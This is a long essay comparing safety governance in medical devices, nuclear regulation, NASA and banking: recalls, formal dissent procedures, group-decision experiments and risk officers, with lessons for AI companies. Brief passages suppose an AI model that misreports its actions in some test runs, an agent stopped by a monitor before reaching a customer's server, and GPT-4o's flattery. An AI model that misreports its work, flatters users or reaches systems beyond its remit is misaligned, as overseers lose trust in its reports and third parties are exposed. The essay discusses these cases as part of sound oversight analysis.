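In June 2021, the Dutch company Philips recalled millions of ventilators and sleep apnoea machines, some made as early as 2009. The foam used to reduce the machines' noise could break down, and patients might then inhale or swallow particles and harmful chemicals.

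FDA inspectors spent several weeks that autumn at the Pennsylvania site of Philips Respironics, the subsidiary that made the machines. According to their list of findings, the company had information from 2015 about crumbling foam. The inspectors counted at least 14 tests, assessments and similar warnings between April 2016 and January 2021. They wrote that executives had known about the possible problem since at least January 2020, and that the company took no further corrective action until April 2021. They also judged its risk analysis inadequate.

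An inspector's list is not a final ruling, and people still disagree about how much harm the foam did. Philips later published tests that it said showed little danger to most users, but FDA found them inadequate to settle this. By the end of 2023, the agency had received more than 500 reports of deaths, though these reports don't establish that the machines caused them. In April 2024, a court approved an agreement that restricted the company's sales of new machines in the United States until it met certain conditions.

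The main failure came after release. A new machine with intact foam could pass every planned check, so the person who authorised its release had no obvious reason to refuse. The complaints and tests should have made the company revisit its risk analysis, and a higher risk estimate should have led it to change the foam or stop shipping. The inspectors described inadequate analysis, and their findings do not centre on anyone overriding a quality manager's veto. The case hardly tested the EU's requirement for a compliance person, which took effect less than three weeks before the recall.

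A stronger veto at release would probably not have helped. A rule written in advance might have, if it had required the company to reconsider the risk after a set number of confirmed complaints about particles. OpenAI has a similar rule for the risks it accepts under its 2026 governance framework. A company also needs someone whose job is to watch for such warnings and who has the authority to halt a product that is already selling well.

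Recall statistics can't show how much good the design rules do. FDA studied the causes of recalls in the 1980s and found that poor design was one of them. Congress authorised design rules in 1990, and they took effect in 1997. FDA found in the mid-2000s that poor design was still causing recalls, but the problem might have been worse without the rules.

### What an AI company could copy

AI companies could adopt named signatures almost immediately. For the hypothetical model that misreports its actions in 2% of test runs, one person could sign that the 2% figure is accurate, another that monitoring will catch the failures, and an executive that the remaining risk is acceptable. If nobody will sign the statement about monitoring, the company knows where the dispute lies. And if the safety team signed only for the 2% figure, the executive can't later claim that the team approved the release.

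The company could also set its release criteria before testing. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm would make a poor design input. "The model misreports its actions in fewer than 1% of runs" is much clearer, as long as the company also specifies the test in advance. If the test requires 299 runs without a failure, a model with a true rate of 1% has only about a 5% chance of passing, but the previous model, which misreported in 0.5% of runs, would fail almost four times in five. If the test instead allows ten failures in 1,700 runs, the 1% model still has about a 5% chance of passing, while the previous model would pass about three times in four and the 2% model would almost never pass.

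The number of attempts also matters, because a model with a 20% chance of passing a test has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tries. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), a federal judge ruled that a drug maker can't simply retest a failed batch until it passes. It has to investigate the failure first. An AI company could adopt this rule and keep the failed results with the release decision.

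Legal backing is harder to copy, but California's SB 53 offers a start. A large developer could write into its published framework that no major release goes ahead without the head of safety's signature, and it could then face a civil penalty for ignoring that promise. The company could still change the framework before the next release, whereas a drug maker can't change a federal regulation.

Other parts of the system depend on conditions that AI companies don't have. Engineers agree on how to measure a device's weight, and the result holds outside the laboratory. AI test results are a less reliable guide to real use, so signing off on them provides less assurance. AI products also change more often than a batch of tablets, which has a fixed recipe. A company may update a model's training, tools and safeguards within weeks. Medical regulators have begun to deal with this by letting makers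 of AI-based devices get a plan of specified changes approved in advance. This works best when the company can predict what each change will do.

Safety staff at AI companies also can't warn that a regulator will refuse approval. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's code for general-purpose AI makes a company wait for approval before launch. For the highest-risk medical devices, FDA can inspect the manufacturer before deciding whether to approve the product. Under FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), inspectors then normally cover the design requirements, review, verification, validation and transfer to production, whereas on a routine inspection they may examine only one element of the design process. A quality manager preparing for the fuller inspection can tell product managers that a weak file may prevent the launch, which gives them a commercial reason to listen.

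The standard for official permission can be fairly low, however. Most medium-risk devices that need the FDA's permission, including the Philips sleep apnoea machines, reach the American market because the maker shows they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Each new device may then be accepted by comparison with the last one, even if nobody has examined the original closely.

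## Formal dissent programmes and how often they change a decision

A signature approving a product doesn't show who thought the approval was a mistake. Three American public bodies have written procedures for raising such objections: NASA, the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants. Their staff can object in writing and have a more senior person consider the objection, but they can't veto the decision.

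### Two kinds of objection at the NRC

NRC employees who have worked on a draft document can refuse to agree to it, which the agency calls non-concurrence. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) sets out the steps. The objector describes the problem on a form, and their supervisor adds comments. The manager responsible for the document records what the agency has done about the objection. The form goes with the document to its signatory, who can sign the document or send it back for more work. The agency then keeps the form as an official record, and the objector has a say in whether it becomes public.

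The signer therefore sees the objection and the reply before deciding. However, a signer with a "compelling reason" can go ahead before anyone has finished evaluating the objection. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) recommended that signers be required to consult the office that runs the programme before using this exception.

Once the agency has taken a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion instead. A panel, normally three people who know the subject and are independent of the dispute, examines it and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The objector can appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official. The agency publishes summaries of these decisions and, if the objector asks, the main records (NRC, 2014).

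The disputed decision is already in force by the time a formal dissent is answered. In December 2016, one of two emergency diesel generators at a reactor in Arizona exploded during a test. The reactor's licence allowed it to run for ten days with one generator out of service. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) extended this to 21 days and then to 62, and staff filed differing opinions against the extensions (Lochbaum, 2017, *NRC's Decision Making*). The agency has usually aimed to settle such cases within 135 business days, or about six months. Even a timely answer would have come long after the 62 days ended, so the objectors could only hope to influence the next request of this kind.

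In March 2026, the NRC cut that target to 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences, which had been taking 59 business days, should now take 11 to 15. Staff who handle a case work on nothing else until they finish it, and they don't re-examine issues the agency has already settled. A new screening tool ranks objections by their importance to safety, and the more important ones get more resources.

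Congress had asked for this link between effort and importance. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had also recommended it, along with ways to settle disputes without escalating them. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said that many past cases were "not all that safety significant" and that reviews would remain as thorough. The agency tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days, but two cases are too few to show whether quality suffered. The ranking needs the most scrutiny. If an employee objects because managers have underestimated a danger, and the ranking relies on the managers' estimate, the objection will get little attention.

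### Formal dissent at NASA

NASA introduced its formal dissent procedure after the shuttle accidents and called it "dissenting opinion" until 2020. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone thinks is not in NASA's best interests, and that is important enough for higher-level managers to review promptly. The technical authorities for engineering, safety and health guide the dissent through the process.

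According to *Dissenting Opinion Process*, a set of NASA training slides, the two sides prepare the case together. They define the issue, list the facts they agree on, and set out each position with its reasons, consequences and a recommendation. They present this to the next level of management and notify the level above that. If the matter is urgent, they can present it orally, but everyone affected must attend and they must still notify the higher level. A dissenter who remains unsatisfied can take the case up level by level, as far as the head of the agency.

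Notifying the second level directly addresses the failure before Challenger's launch, when the engineers' objection never reached the head of the shuttle programme. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* point out that the joint statement gives the next manager an efficient presentation of the dispute even if the two sides fail to agree. Writing it may also show them whether they disagree about a fact or about how much risk to accept. But an engineer may find it hard to draft a fair statement with a manager who resents the objection.

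NASA asks for a timely decision but sets no deadline. That makes sense when some disputes arise hours before a launch and others years before, but a dissenter whose manager is slow has no missed deadline to cite.

### What goes into the file at the FDA

FDA regulations allow employees who have worked on a matter to put their written views in its file, which must also record any significant differences of opinion and how the agency resolved them. A 2007 law goes further for new drugs. It requires the FDA to publish its reviews after approving a drug, including disagreements within the team and an explanation from any official who rejected the reviewers' conclusions. Managers may not change a scientific review once the reviewer has finished it. Under a rule like this, the Bard reviewers' recommendation would have reached Google's senior leaders whatever the reviewers' manager thought of it.

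An FDA employee who wants more than a note in the file can start a scientific dispute. The employee's own centre, such as the one that regulates drugs, handles it first. Appeals go to a board led by the agency's chief scientist, which checks whether the centre followed its procedures and properly considered the evidence. The board advises the commissioner, who heads the agency and makes the final decision. According to Harrison's comparison of several organisations, FDA officials who decide against a recommendation must explain why in a memo, and an ombudsman is the contact point for disputes.

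### How many dissents change anything

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the best figures, though they are poor. In 2002, a panel of managers and a union representative read all 47 differing views and opinions that staff had submitted since the previous review in 1994, looking for people who deserved recognition. The NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002) recommended awards for two employees because their objections had "resulted in changed and improved regulatory decisions". At least 4% of the cases therefore changed a decision for the better.

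The true share may well be higher. The panel recommended letters of commendation for five other people and found that another six had already been recognised. It did not record whether those 11 people had changed a decision. If they all had, the share would be 28%. Other objections could have led to smaller changes that the panel did not think worth an award.

| Procedure | Cases | Known to have changed a decision | Time taken |
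|---|---|---|---|
| NRC differing views and opinions, 1994 to about 2001 | 47 | At least 2 | Often longer than the rules allowed |
| NRC differing opinions, 2004 to 2014 | 28 filed, 24 decided | No figure | Usual goal of 135 business days, not always met |
| NRC non-concurrences, March 2007 to March 2010 | At least 20 | No figure | 59 business days on average before 2026 |
| NASA formal dissents | No published count | No figure | No figure |
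| FDA scientific disputes | No published count | No figure | No general figure |

In 2010 the NRC could not count its non-concurrences. Auditors found seven by searching the agency's records for the required label, and found more through other searches and by chance. By 2018 the agency had a tracking system, but could confirm only the complaints about how long cases took. Harrison urged the NRC to record which objections had made a positive difference. He also noted that NASA and the FDA used only staff surveys to measure how well their programmes worked.

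The names of these procedures can mislead anyone counting cases from news reports. Flying (2025) reported that in July 2025 more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent the agency's interim head a letter against White House policies and presented it as their formal dissent. This was a public protest, and nothing suggests that it went through NASA's formal dissent procedure.

Staff at the NRC use both of its procedures about ten times a year or less, out of thousands of decisions. A low number could mean that colleagues settle nearly everything by talking, or that people are afraid to file. Harrison's interviewees mostly agreed that the number can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so it doesn't measure success. They also thought nobody could count the disagreements people resolve informally, some of which may end well only because someone would otherwise file a formal objection.

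### Fear of retaliation

Two surveys of objectors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, both from around 2013, give opposite impressions. In one, all nine respondents, who had filed differing opinions, felt that managers had heard their views. Seven thought the process had added value to the final decision, and six had received an award. In the other, 75% of staff who had used the non-concurrence process reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work, and only 32% said managers had fully considered their views, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014).

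The first survey went only to the 12 objectors who still worked at the agency, so it missed anyone who had left unhappy. The procedures also differ, in that a non-concurrence interrupts work on a document that the objector's colleagues and managers are trying to finish. That probably causes more resentment than a challenge to an old position.

Performance reviews can partly show whether staff were punished for objecting. The 2010 auditors compared objectors' ratings before and after they filed, and found three people whose scores had fallen. Nothing in the appraisals linked the lower scores to the objections, but a manager who wanted to punish someone would be unlikely to write that down. Some ratings also fall every year, so comparing the objectors with similar staff who had never objected would have been more informative.

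Many more people fear retaliation than report it. In the NRC's 2014 account, 18% of staff worried that filing a differing opinion could harm their career, and 46% were unsure. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that 68% said in a 2015 survey that they could raise any concern without fear, and that an internal study later found there may have been five reports of reprisal in three years. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the agency, but the figures are the NRC's. In 2026 the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Congress that the agency had confirmed no violations of whistleblower protection by its supervisors in the previous financial year. This is reassuring about proven cases, but it doesn't show how many employees decided not to file. AI companies' reporting channels have the same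 problem, and outsiders check them less.

### The approval of eteplirsen

The FDA's best-documented dispute concerned eteplirsen, Sarepta Therapeutics' drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Patients make almost none of the muscle protein dystrophin. Eteplirsen helps their cells skip a faulty part of the dystrophin gene and make a shortened version of the protein. It is meant for the roughly 13% of patients whose mutations suit this method.

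The main trial had 12 boys. Four received a placebo for the first 24 weeks, and after that everyone got the drug. Sarepta then compared the boys' walking test results with the records of untreated boys from elsewhere. Such comparisons can mislead because walking tests depend partly on effort, and families in a trial may differ from others. In April 2016, most of the FDA's outside advisers who voted found that the walking results did not show that the drug worked.

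The FDA could still grant accelerated approval, which requires a drug to change a biological measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company can confirm the benefit later. The advisers voted 7 to 6 that the dystrophin evidence didn't meet this standard either. In June, the FDA asked Sarepta for muscle samples from another trial. In the 12 boys with usable samples, average dystrophin had risen from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44% after 48 weeks.

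Both sides accepted that the drug had probably produced some dystrophin, but they disagreed about whether such a small amount could help. Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the review, agreed with his reviewers that it was far too little, and feared that approval would lower the standard for other drugs. Janet Woodcock, the director of the drug centre, thought that even a small amount might help, and that the law allowed flexibility for rare, fatal diseases with no good treatment. They were disputing the standard as well as the facts, since "reasonably likely" has no agreed numerical definition.

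Woodcock overruled the reviewers in a memo on 14 July. Unger appealed four days later and called the drug a "scientifically elegant placebo". Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, led the board that heard the appeal, and she agreed with him that the evidence fell short. In its report, the board also raised concerns about how early and how closely Woodcock had been involved. Before the reviewers had finished their written reviews, she had made clear that she favoured approval. According to the record, she had also mentioned Sarepta's need for money to continue its research.

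The commissioner, Robert Califf, let Woodcock's decision stand on 16 September, 60 days after the appeal. He accepted that experts could reasonably disagree and deferred to her judgement as centre director. The FDA approved the drug three days later and published the reviews, the appeal and the replies.

Later research did not settle the matter quickly. The FDA required a trial comparing the approved dose with higher ones and wanted it finished by late 2020, but the trial only started that year. It has no placebo group. Better results at a higher dose would suggest the drug has some effect, but no difference could mean that all the doses work or that none does. Another study, published in 2021, compared treated boys with untreated boys who had different mutations. Its investigators concluded that the comparison was not fair because those mutations lead to a different course of disease. European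 regulators, who had much the same evidence as the FDA, refused to approve the drug in 2018.

The closest thing to a proper test was a placebo-controlled trial of two related drugs that work in the same way on other parts of the gene. Unger's office rejected the first of these drugs in 2019, but Sarepta appealed and a more senior official approved it within months. In November 2025, Sarepta announced that the trial had missed its main goal. The company blamed disruption from Covid and pointed to better results among boys whom the pandemic hadn't affected. The result fits Unger's doubts better than Woodcock's hopes, although the trial did not test eteplirsen itself.

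The dissent did not change the decision or stop the FDA from applying the same reasoning to the next drug. But the argument produced some evidence, because the FDA would otherwise have had less reason to ask for the new muscle samples. Woodcock also had to defend a specific claim about small amounts of dystrophin, which later trials can test, whereas nobody could have tested a general statement that the benefits outweighed the risks.

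### Staff overruled in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Vinay Prasad, the new head of the FDA's vaccine centre, overruled his reviewers in the opposite direction. They had recommended approving Covid vaccines from Novavax and Moderna for people aged 12 and over. Prasad limited both vaccines to people aged 65 and over and younger people with a condition that put them at higher risk. He wrote that the benefit to healthy younger people was too uncertain to justify even rare side effects. The FDA published his memos, and the New York Times reported the dispute that July.

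Doctors could then compare Prasad's reasons with his staff's, much as they could with Woodcock's. Unlike a safety veto, which can only stop things, a dissent procedure works whether managers have been too lax or too strict. The vaccine case also shows the procedure's limits, because neither the reviewers' written recommendation nor the certainty of publication prevented the change.

In a less prominent case, NRC staff told the agency's commissioners in a paper on reactor inspections that someone had filed a non-concurrence over a proposed change to a screening test, which determines which of a plant operator's failings count as more than minor. The commissioners approved what appears to be the same proposal on 25 March 2026 and gave instructions for revising the test, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The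 objector seems to have lost, but the commissioners at least knew of the objection.

### Whether recorded dissent is a ritual

Critics argue that these procedures let managers feel they have listened when they have only replied to the objector and then done what they had always intended. The NRC's own records offer some support for this. When the inspector general's staff asked what made a non-concurrence successful, some of the managers who signed documents said it was enough that someone had raised a differing view, while objectors also wanted management to consider it. Senior NRC managers later agreed that they would keep both programmes even if no objection ever changed a decision, because they valued giving staff a formal way to speak and get an answer.

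That is a respectable reason to have a complaints procedure, but a weak reason to rely on it to prevent accidents. Staff who come to see the procedure as a courtesy will stop using it for important objections. It can even do harm if a board or regulator sees that a complaint is on file and assumes somebody has dealt with the problem.

A low success rate doesn't prove the critics right. Suppose each dissent takes 1 unit of staff time and a wrong decision does the equivalent of 100 units of damage. The programme breaks even if one dissent in 100 corrects a wrong decision, and the NRC's rate of at least two in 47 is more than four times that. If a wrong decision does only 10 units of damage, one dissent in ten has to succeed. The same calculation supports spending less time on minor objections, as the NRC now does, provided someone can identify them early.

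Nuke Power Talk (2014), a blog that defended non-concurrence, argued that it gets someone independent to look at a decision before it is final. It accepted that the agency often upholds the original decision but noted that some objections had changed the agency's direction. A manager who expects a challenge may also prepare a better case from the start. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because a decision improved in this way looks the same as one that would have been good anyway.

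The stronger reply is that recorded objections help people outside the organisation check its decisions. In September 2026, two senior Democrats on the congressional committees that fund the NRC asked it for every non-concurrence and differing opinion on its current reforms, with management's response to each. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), also asked for the evidence behind dozens of rule changes. Members of Congress can't check all of those changes themselves, but because the agency has to keep the objections, they can use them to find the changes that its own experts doubted.

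A written objection on file need not harm a manager's career. Woodcock became the FDA's acting commissioner in 2021, and Califf returned as commissioner the following year. Their careers should not have suffered, since making an unpopular judgement in good faith was their job. But a manager who expects no consequences has less reason to take a written objection seriously, so an objection is most useful when someone with power over the decision reads it in time to change it.

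An organisation could test fairly easily whether its own procedure affects decisions. Before reading each objection, the decision-maker would write down what they intended to do and why, and afterwards would record what they did. If 50 objections changed neither the decisions, nor their conditions, nor the reasons for them, critics who call the procedure a ritual would have a good case. The NRC, with ten or fewer cases a year, would need at least five years to collect that many.

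## Experiments and statistics on dissent and independent control

In a laboratory, researchers can create dozens of disagreements in a few weeks and know in advance which answer is right, but their participants are mostly students with little to lose. Company statistics come from decisions with real stakes, but strong safety staff are not randomly assigned to companies, so it is harder to tell what caused the results.

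### When the evidence is scattered

Before a release, one employee may know that a safeguard failed in a trial, and another may know that customers plan to rely on it, but nobody knows both. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile, where a group can find the best option only by pooling facts that each member holds alone. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested whether disagreement helps groups pool those facts and find the best option.

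Researchers asked 447 students to act as three-person committees choosing an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good traits and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. But each student read only six traits per candidate, selected so that the best candidate appeared to have three good and three bad, and the others four good and two bad. In earlier trials, 87% of students who read all the traits chose the best candidate, compared with 11% of those who read the partial version.

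The researchers asked each student to name a favourite candidate, then formed some groups whose members agreed and others whose members disagreed. Every group had to decide unanimously and knew that one candidate was clearly the best.

| Members' views before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same weaker candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
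| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| All had read the full information | 19 | 100% |

Even dissenters who were wrong seem to have helped. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that started in agreement. They also mentioned more of the facts in the best candidate's favour. One group that started in agreement exchanged no facts, because its members just named their favourite and chose it. An objector at an AI company may be useful without having identified the real problem. The GPT-4o testers disliked the model's tone and didn't name flattery as the fault, but discussing their unease for longer might have led someone to identify it.

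The benefit of a mistaken dissenter is less certain than it appears in the table. If three of the 28 agreeing groups, rather than two, had found the best candidate, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. The evidence that a correct dissenter helps is much stronger, but the researchers couldn't choose at random who that would be, and students who preferred the best candidate from the start may also have been better judges or more persistent.

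Earlier experiments gave mixed results. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus found that groups split two against two chose the best option 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups given information that favoured one option. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that at most 15 of the 57 groups in that experiment held the views the researchers had planned. In a 2002 experiment by some of the same team, a lone dissenter barely helped (5% of groups succeeded, compared with 0% without one), while groups in which all three members disagreed succeeded half the time. In the 2006 experiment, it made no difference whether one member dissented or all three held different views. Disagreement probably helps, but nobody knows how much.

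The students also had no reason to hide what they knew. Toma and Butera note in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* that people making a decision together often have competing incentives, as product and safety staff do. The groups also had to be unanimous, so every dissenter had a veto, which most safety advisers lack. The benefit came from longer and less one-sided discussion, so a written objection that a manager reads alone may not have the same effect.

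### Genuine and assigned dissenters

If everyone at a release meeting agrees, the company could ask someone to argue the other side as a devil's advocate. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared people in this role with people who really disagreed. Participants either knew that the advocate believed the assigned position, knew that the advocate didn't believe it, or didn't know either way. The genuine dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three advocates. Even advocates who believed their position did worse, so being told to object may weaken an objection.

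Charlan Nemeth described a related experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and read arguments they thought came from other people. Two of these people shared the participant's preference for a low award. In some versions, another person argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in participants' thinking had to come from what they believed about the dissenter. Nemeth and colleagues report that in an earlier comparison, a devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held.

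Safety staff fall between the two kinds of dissenter. They usually mean what they say, but a product manager may discount their objections because looking for danger is their job. If so, a warning from a product manager, or from a safety researcher who usually approves releases, would count for more. The experiments didn't test professional critics, so this is only a guess.

An assigned critic still seems better than none. A 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, summarised by De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* cites similar findings for dialectical inquiry, in which groups debate plans built on opposing assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* compared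 the two methods in 25 groups. Groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. Some of the benefit may come from structured discussion, whoever plays the critic.

A company can also combine real disagreement with an assigned devil's advocate. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports an experiment in which three-person groups repeatedly divided money between two options. Groups persisted less with a losing option when their members already disagreed and one of them also played devil's advocate. Perhaps the formal role made it easier for members to keep disagreeing. When a launch is delayed, a team that has already spent months on the model may similarly find it hard to give up.

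In a meta-analysis of research on team conflict, which combined the results of many studies, De Dreu and Weingart noted that the benefit of disagreement breaks down quickly as conflict becomes more intense. A larger meta-analysis by Frank de Wit and colleagues in 2012, covering 116 studies, produced somewhat more encouraging results. Disagreement about the work was more favorably related to performance when it was less bound up with personal friction, and when the people disagreeing were top managers. The shouting reported in NASA's Starliner dispute was therefore a problem, even though the objectors won.

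### How lucky escapes affect judgement

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or narrowly escaped failure partly by chance. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both differently from the one who failed. A company that rewards managers for launches without visible harm could make the same mistake and promote people for good luck.

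In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley had participants choose between a safer and a riskier option, and told only some of them about earlier near misses. Those who knew about the near misses chose the riskier option more often, even though they had just learned how close things had come to going wrong.

Surviving a near miss is some evidence of safety, so it is reasonable to relax a little afterward. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of disaster on each flight is either 1% or 20%, with both equally likely, for an average risk of 10.5%. After one safe flight, the average should fall to about 9.5%. If the flight also came back with damage the design wasn't supposed to allow, the engineer might have to raise the estimate again. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were reasoning this way, and concluded that they felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate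 of the probability. This fits the pattern at NASA before Challenger, where each safe return made O-ring damage easier to accept the next time.

*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. An AI company could therefore describe its near misses in the second way. "The monitor stopped the agent" and "the agent would have reached a customer's server if the monitor had been offline" may describe the same incident, but the latter makes the role of luck much clearer.

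The participants judged invented projects. Real managers know more about their systems, but they also have a launch to defend, which could strengthen the effect. The NASA participants make it harder to dismiss the ratings as a mistake only students make.

### Banks with powerful risk officers

Banks have long had a dispute similar to the one between product and safety staff. Traders can earn large bonuses from bets that usually make money but occasionally lose very large sums, and risk officers are supposed to restrain them. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied whether banks with stronger risk officers did better. The sample was 72 listed US banking groups, which held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

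From company filings for 1994 to 2009, they collected six facts about each bank in each year:

- whether it had a chief risk officer, or someone equivalent, responsible for risk across the whole bank
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how their pay, leaving out shares and options, compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with experience in banking or finance
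- whether the committee met more often than the average for all the banks

They combined these facts into an index using principal component analysis, which weights the items so that one number captures as much as possible of how they vary together. This avoids choosing the weights by hand, but the weights depend on which features tend to occur together, so they don't show which of the six reduces risk. Companies don't have to disclose a risk officer's pay if the officer is not among the five best-paid executives, so in those cases Ellul and Yerramilli assumed it was just below the fifth-highest. This assumption probably overstated the importance of weak risk officers and made an effect harder to find. Two other versions of the index gave similar results.

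Tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, had a mean of 4.7%. Banks whose index before the financial crisis was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between banks, had about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, when a bank's own index rose by the same amount, its tail risk the following year was about 13% lower. That would reduce the average fall on a very bad day from 4.7% to about 4.1%, which is useful but not enough to prevent a crisis.

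In a 2010 version of their paper, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with stronger controls held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives during the crisis. In the later version, neither difference was statistically significant once they accounted for the unusual behaviour of the largest banks, but the link between stronger controls and tail risk remained significant.

### Whether cautious banks simply appoint strong risk officers

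A cautious bank may take fewer risks and also appoint a powerful risk officer, even if the officer has no effect on risk. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by comparing each bank with itself in other years, so a bank's permanent caution could not explain why its risk fell when its controls became stronger.

But a bad experience can make a bank more cautious, leading it to strengthen its controls and reduce its risks at the same time. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses the average change in the index at similar banks to look for changes in controls that did not come from the bank's own change of mind. If a bank promotes its risk officer because its competitors have done so, the promotion reveals less about its own appetite for risk. This method requires that the competitors' changes affect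 the bank's risk only through its controls. A scare that made all the banks cautious at once would bias the result.

Ellul and Yerramilli also used a statistical method that accounts for each bank's past risk, and concluded that changes in caution could not explain the whole result. They accepted that both explanations probably matter in practice and are very hard to separate.

Their own data offer some support for the sceptics. Banks that suffered the largest share-price falls during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker controls over the following decade, and they did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk persists for years, even after heavy losses. *Bank CEO Materialism, Corporate Culture and Risk* suggests a possible common cause of weak controls and high risk. Banks whose chief executives were classed as materialistic had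 both weaker risk management and more tail risk. A reckless chief executive at an AI company might likewise release dangerous models and also choose a weak head of safety, in which case replacing only the head of safety would achieve little.

Tail risk also measures shareholders' losses. A bank's risk officer and its shareholders both want to avoid a collapse in the share price. But a head of safety at an AI company may be trying to prevent harm that falls mostly on strangers, so the chief executive has less reason to welcome safety advice.

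### When the law required risk officers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed in response to the financial crisis, created something closer to an experiment. Listed banking groups with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. Some banks had already done so, while others acted because the law required it.

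Balasubramanyan and colleagues used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They first compared how risk changed at banks that the law forced to add a committee or risk officer with how it changed at banks that already complied. They then compared banks just above each size limit with banks just below it that had no committee or risk officer. Neither comparison showed that the new committees or officers reduced risk, and the first gave weak evidence that risk officers increased it.

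Risk fell across the banks after the law passed, including at those where nothing had changed. Someone comparing only the years before and after would have credited the decline to the new risk officers. AI companies' claims about their own reforms need the same caution. A company that has fewer incidents after appointing a head of safety may also have improved its models or monitoring.

Finding no effect doesn't prove that none exists, especially with so few banks near the limits. The second comparison, on risk officers, covered banks with between $20 billion and $80 billion in assets, so it reveals little about the largest banks. But the two studies may not contradict each other. By Ellul and Yerramilli's broad definition, every bank in their sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, so banks' scores on their index then differed because of the officer's rank and pay and the board committee.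 Dodd-Frank required an officer with suitable experience who reported to the chief executive and the risk committee, but it could not make the bank pay the officer well or listen to the officer. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also consider the two sets of results compatible.

Other research they cite supports this, though not consistently. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2010) found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had higher share returns in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Having a risk committee made no difference. Christopher Hines and Gary Peters (2015) concluded that committees that financial companies set up voluntarily had a largely symbolic effect. Benjamin Keys and colleagues (2009) found that mortgage lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay had fewer defaults.

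Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) found that banks took on more risk, measured by their use of derivatives, after hiring a chief risk officer. They blamed moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks. A product team might likewise be less careful because it expects the safety team to catch its mistakes.

The bank evidence therefore gives little reason to think that a new title or committee alone makes a company safer. It offers more support, though not proof, for giving the person in charge of risk high rank, good pay and direct access to the board.

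### Internal complaints and later lawsuits

Many complaints from staff could mean that a company is in trouble, or that its staff trust the complaints procedure. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer major lawsuits and paid less to settle them, according to FCPA Compliance Report's *Advantages of a Whistleblower Hotline*, which covered an earlier version of the research. In a 2018 Harvard Business Review article, Stubben and Welch reported that companies whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

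A company can receive more reports than another even though it has fewer problems. For example, staff at one company might report 20 of 50 problems, while staff at another report only ten of 100. The first company receives twice as many reports, but managers at the second have 90 problems they don't know about, compared with 30 at the first.

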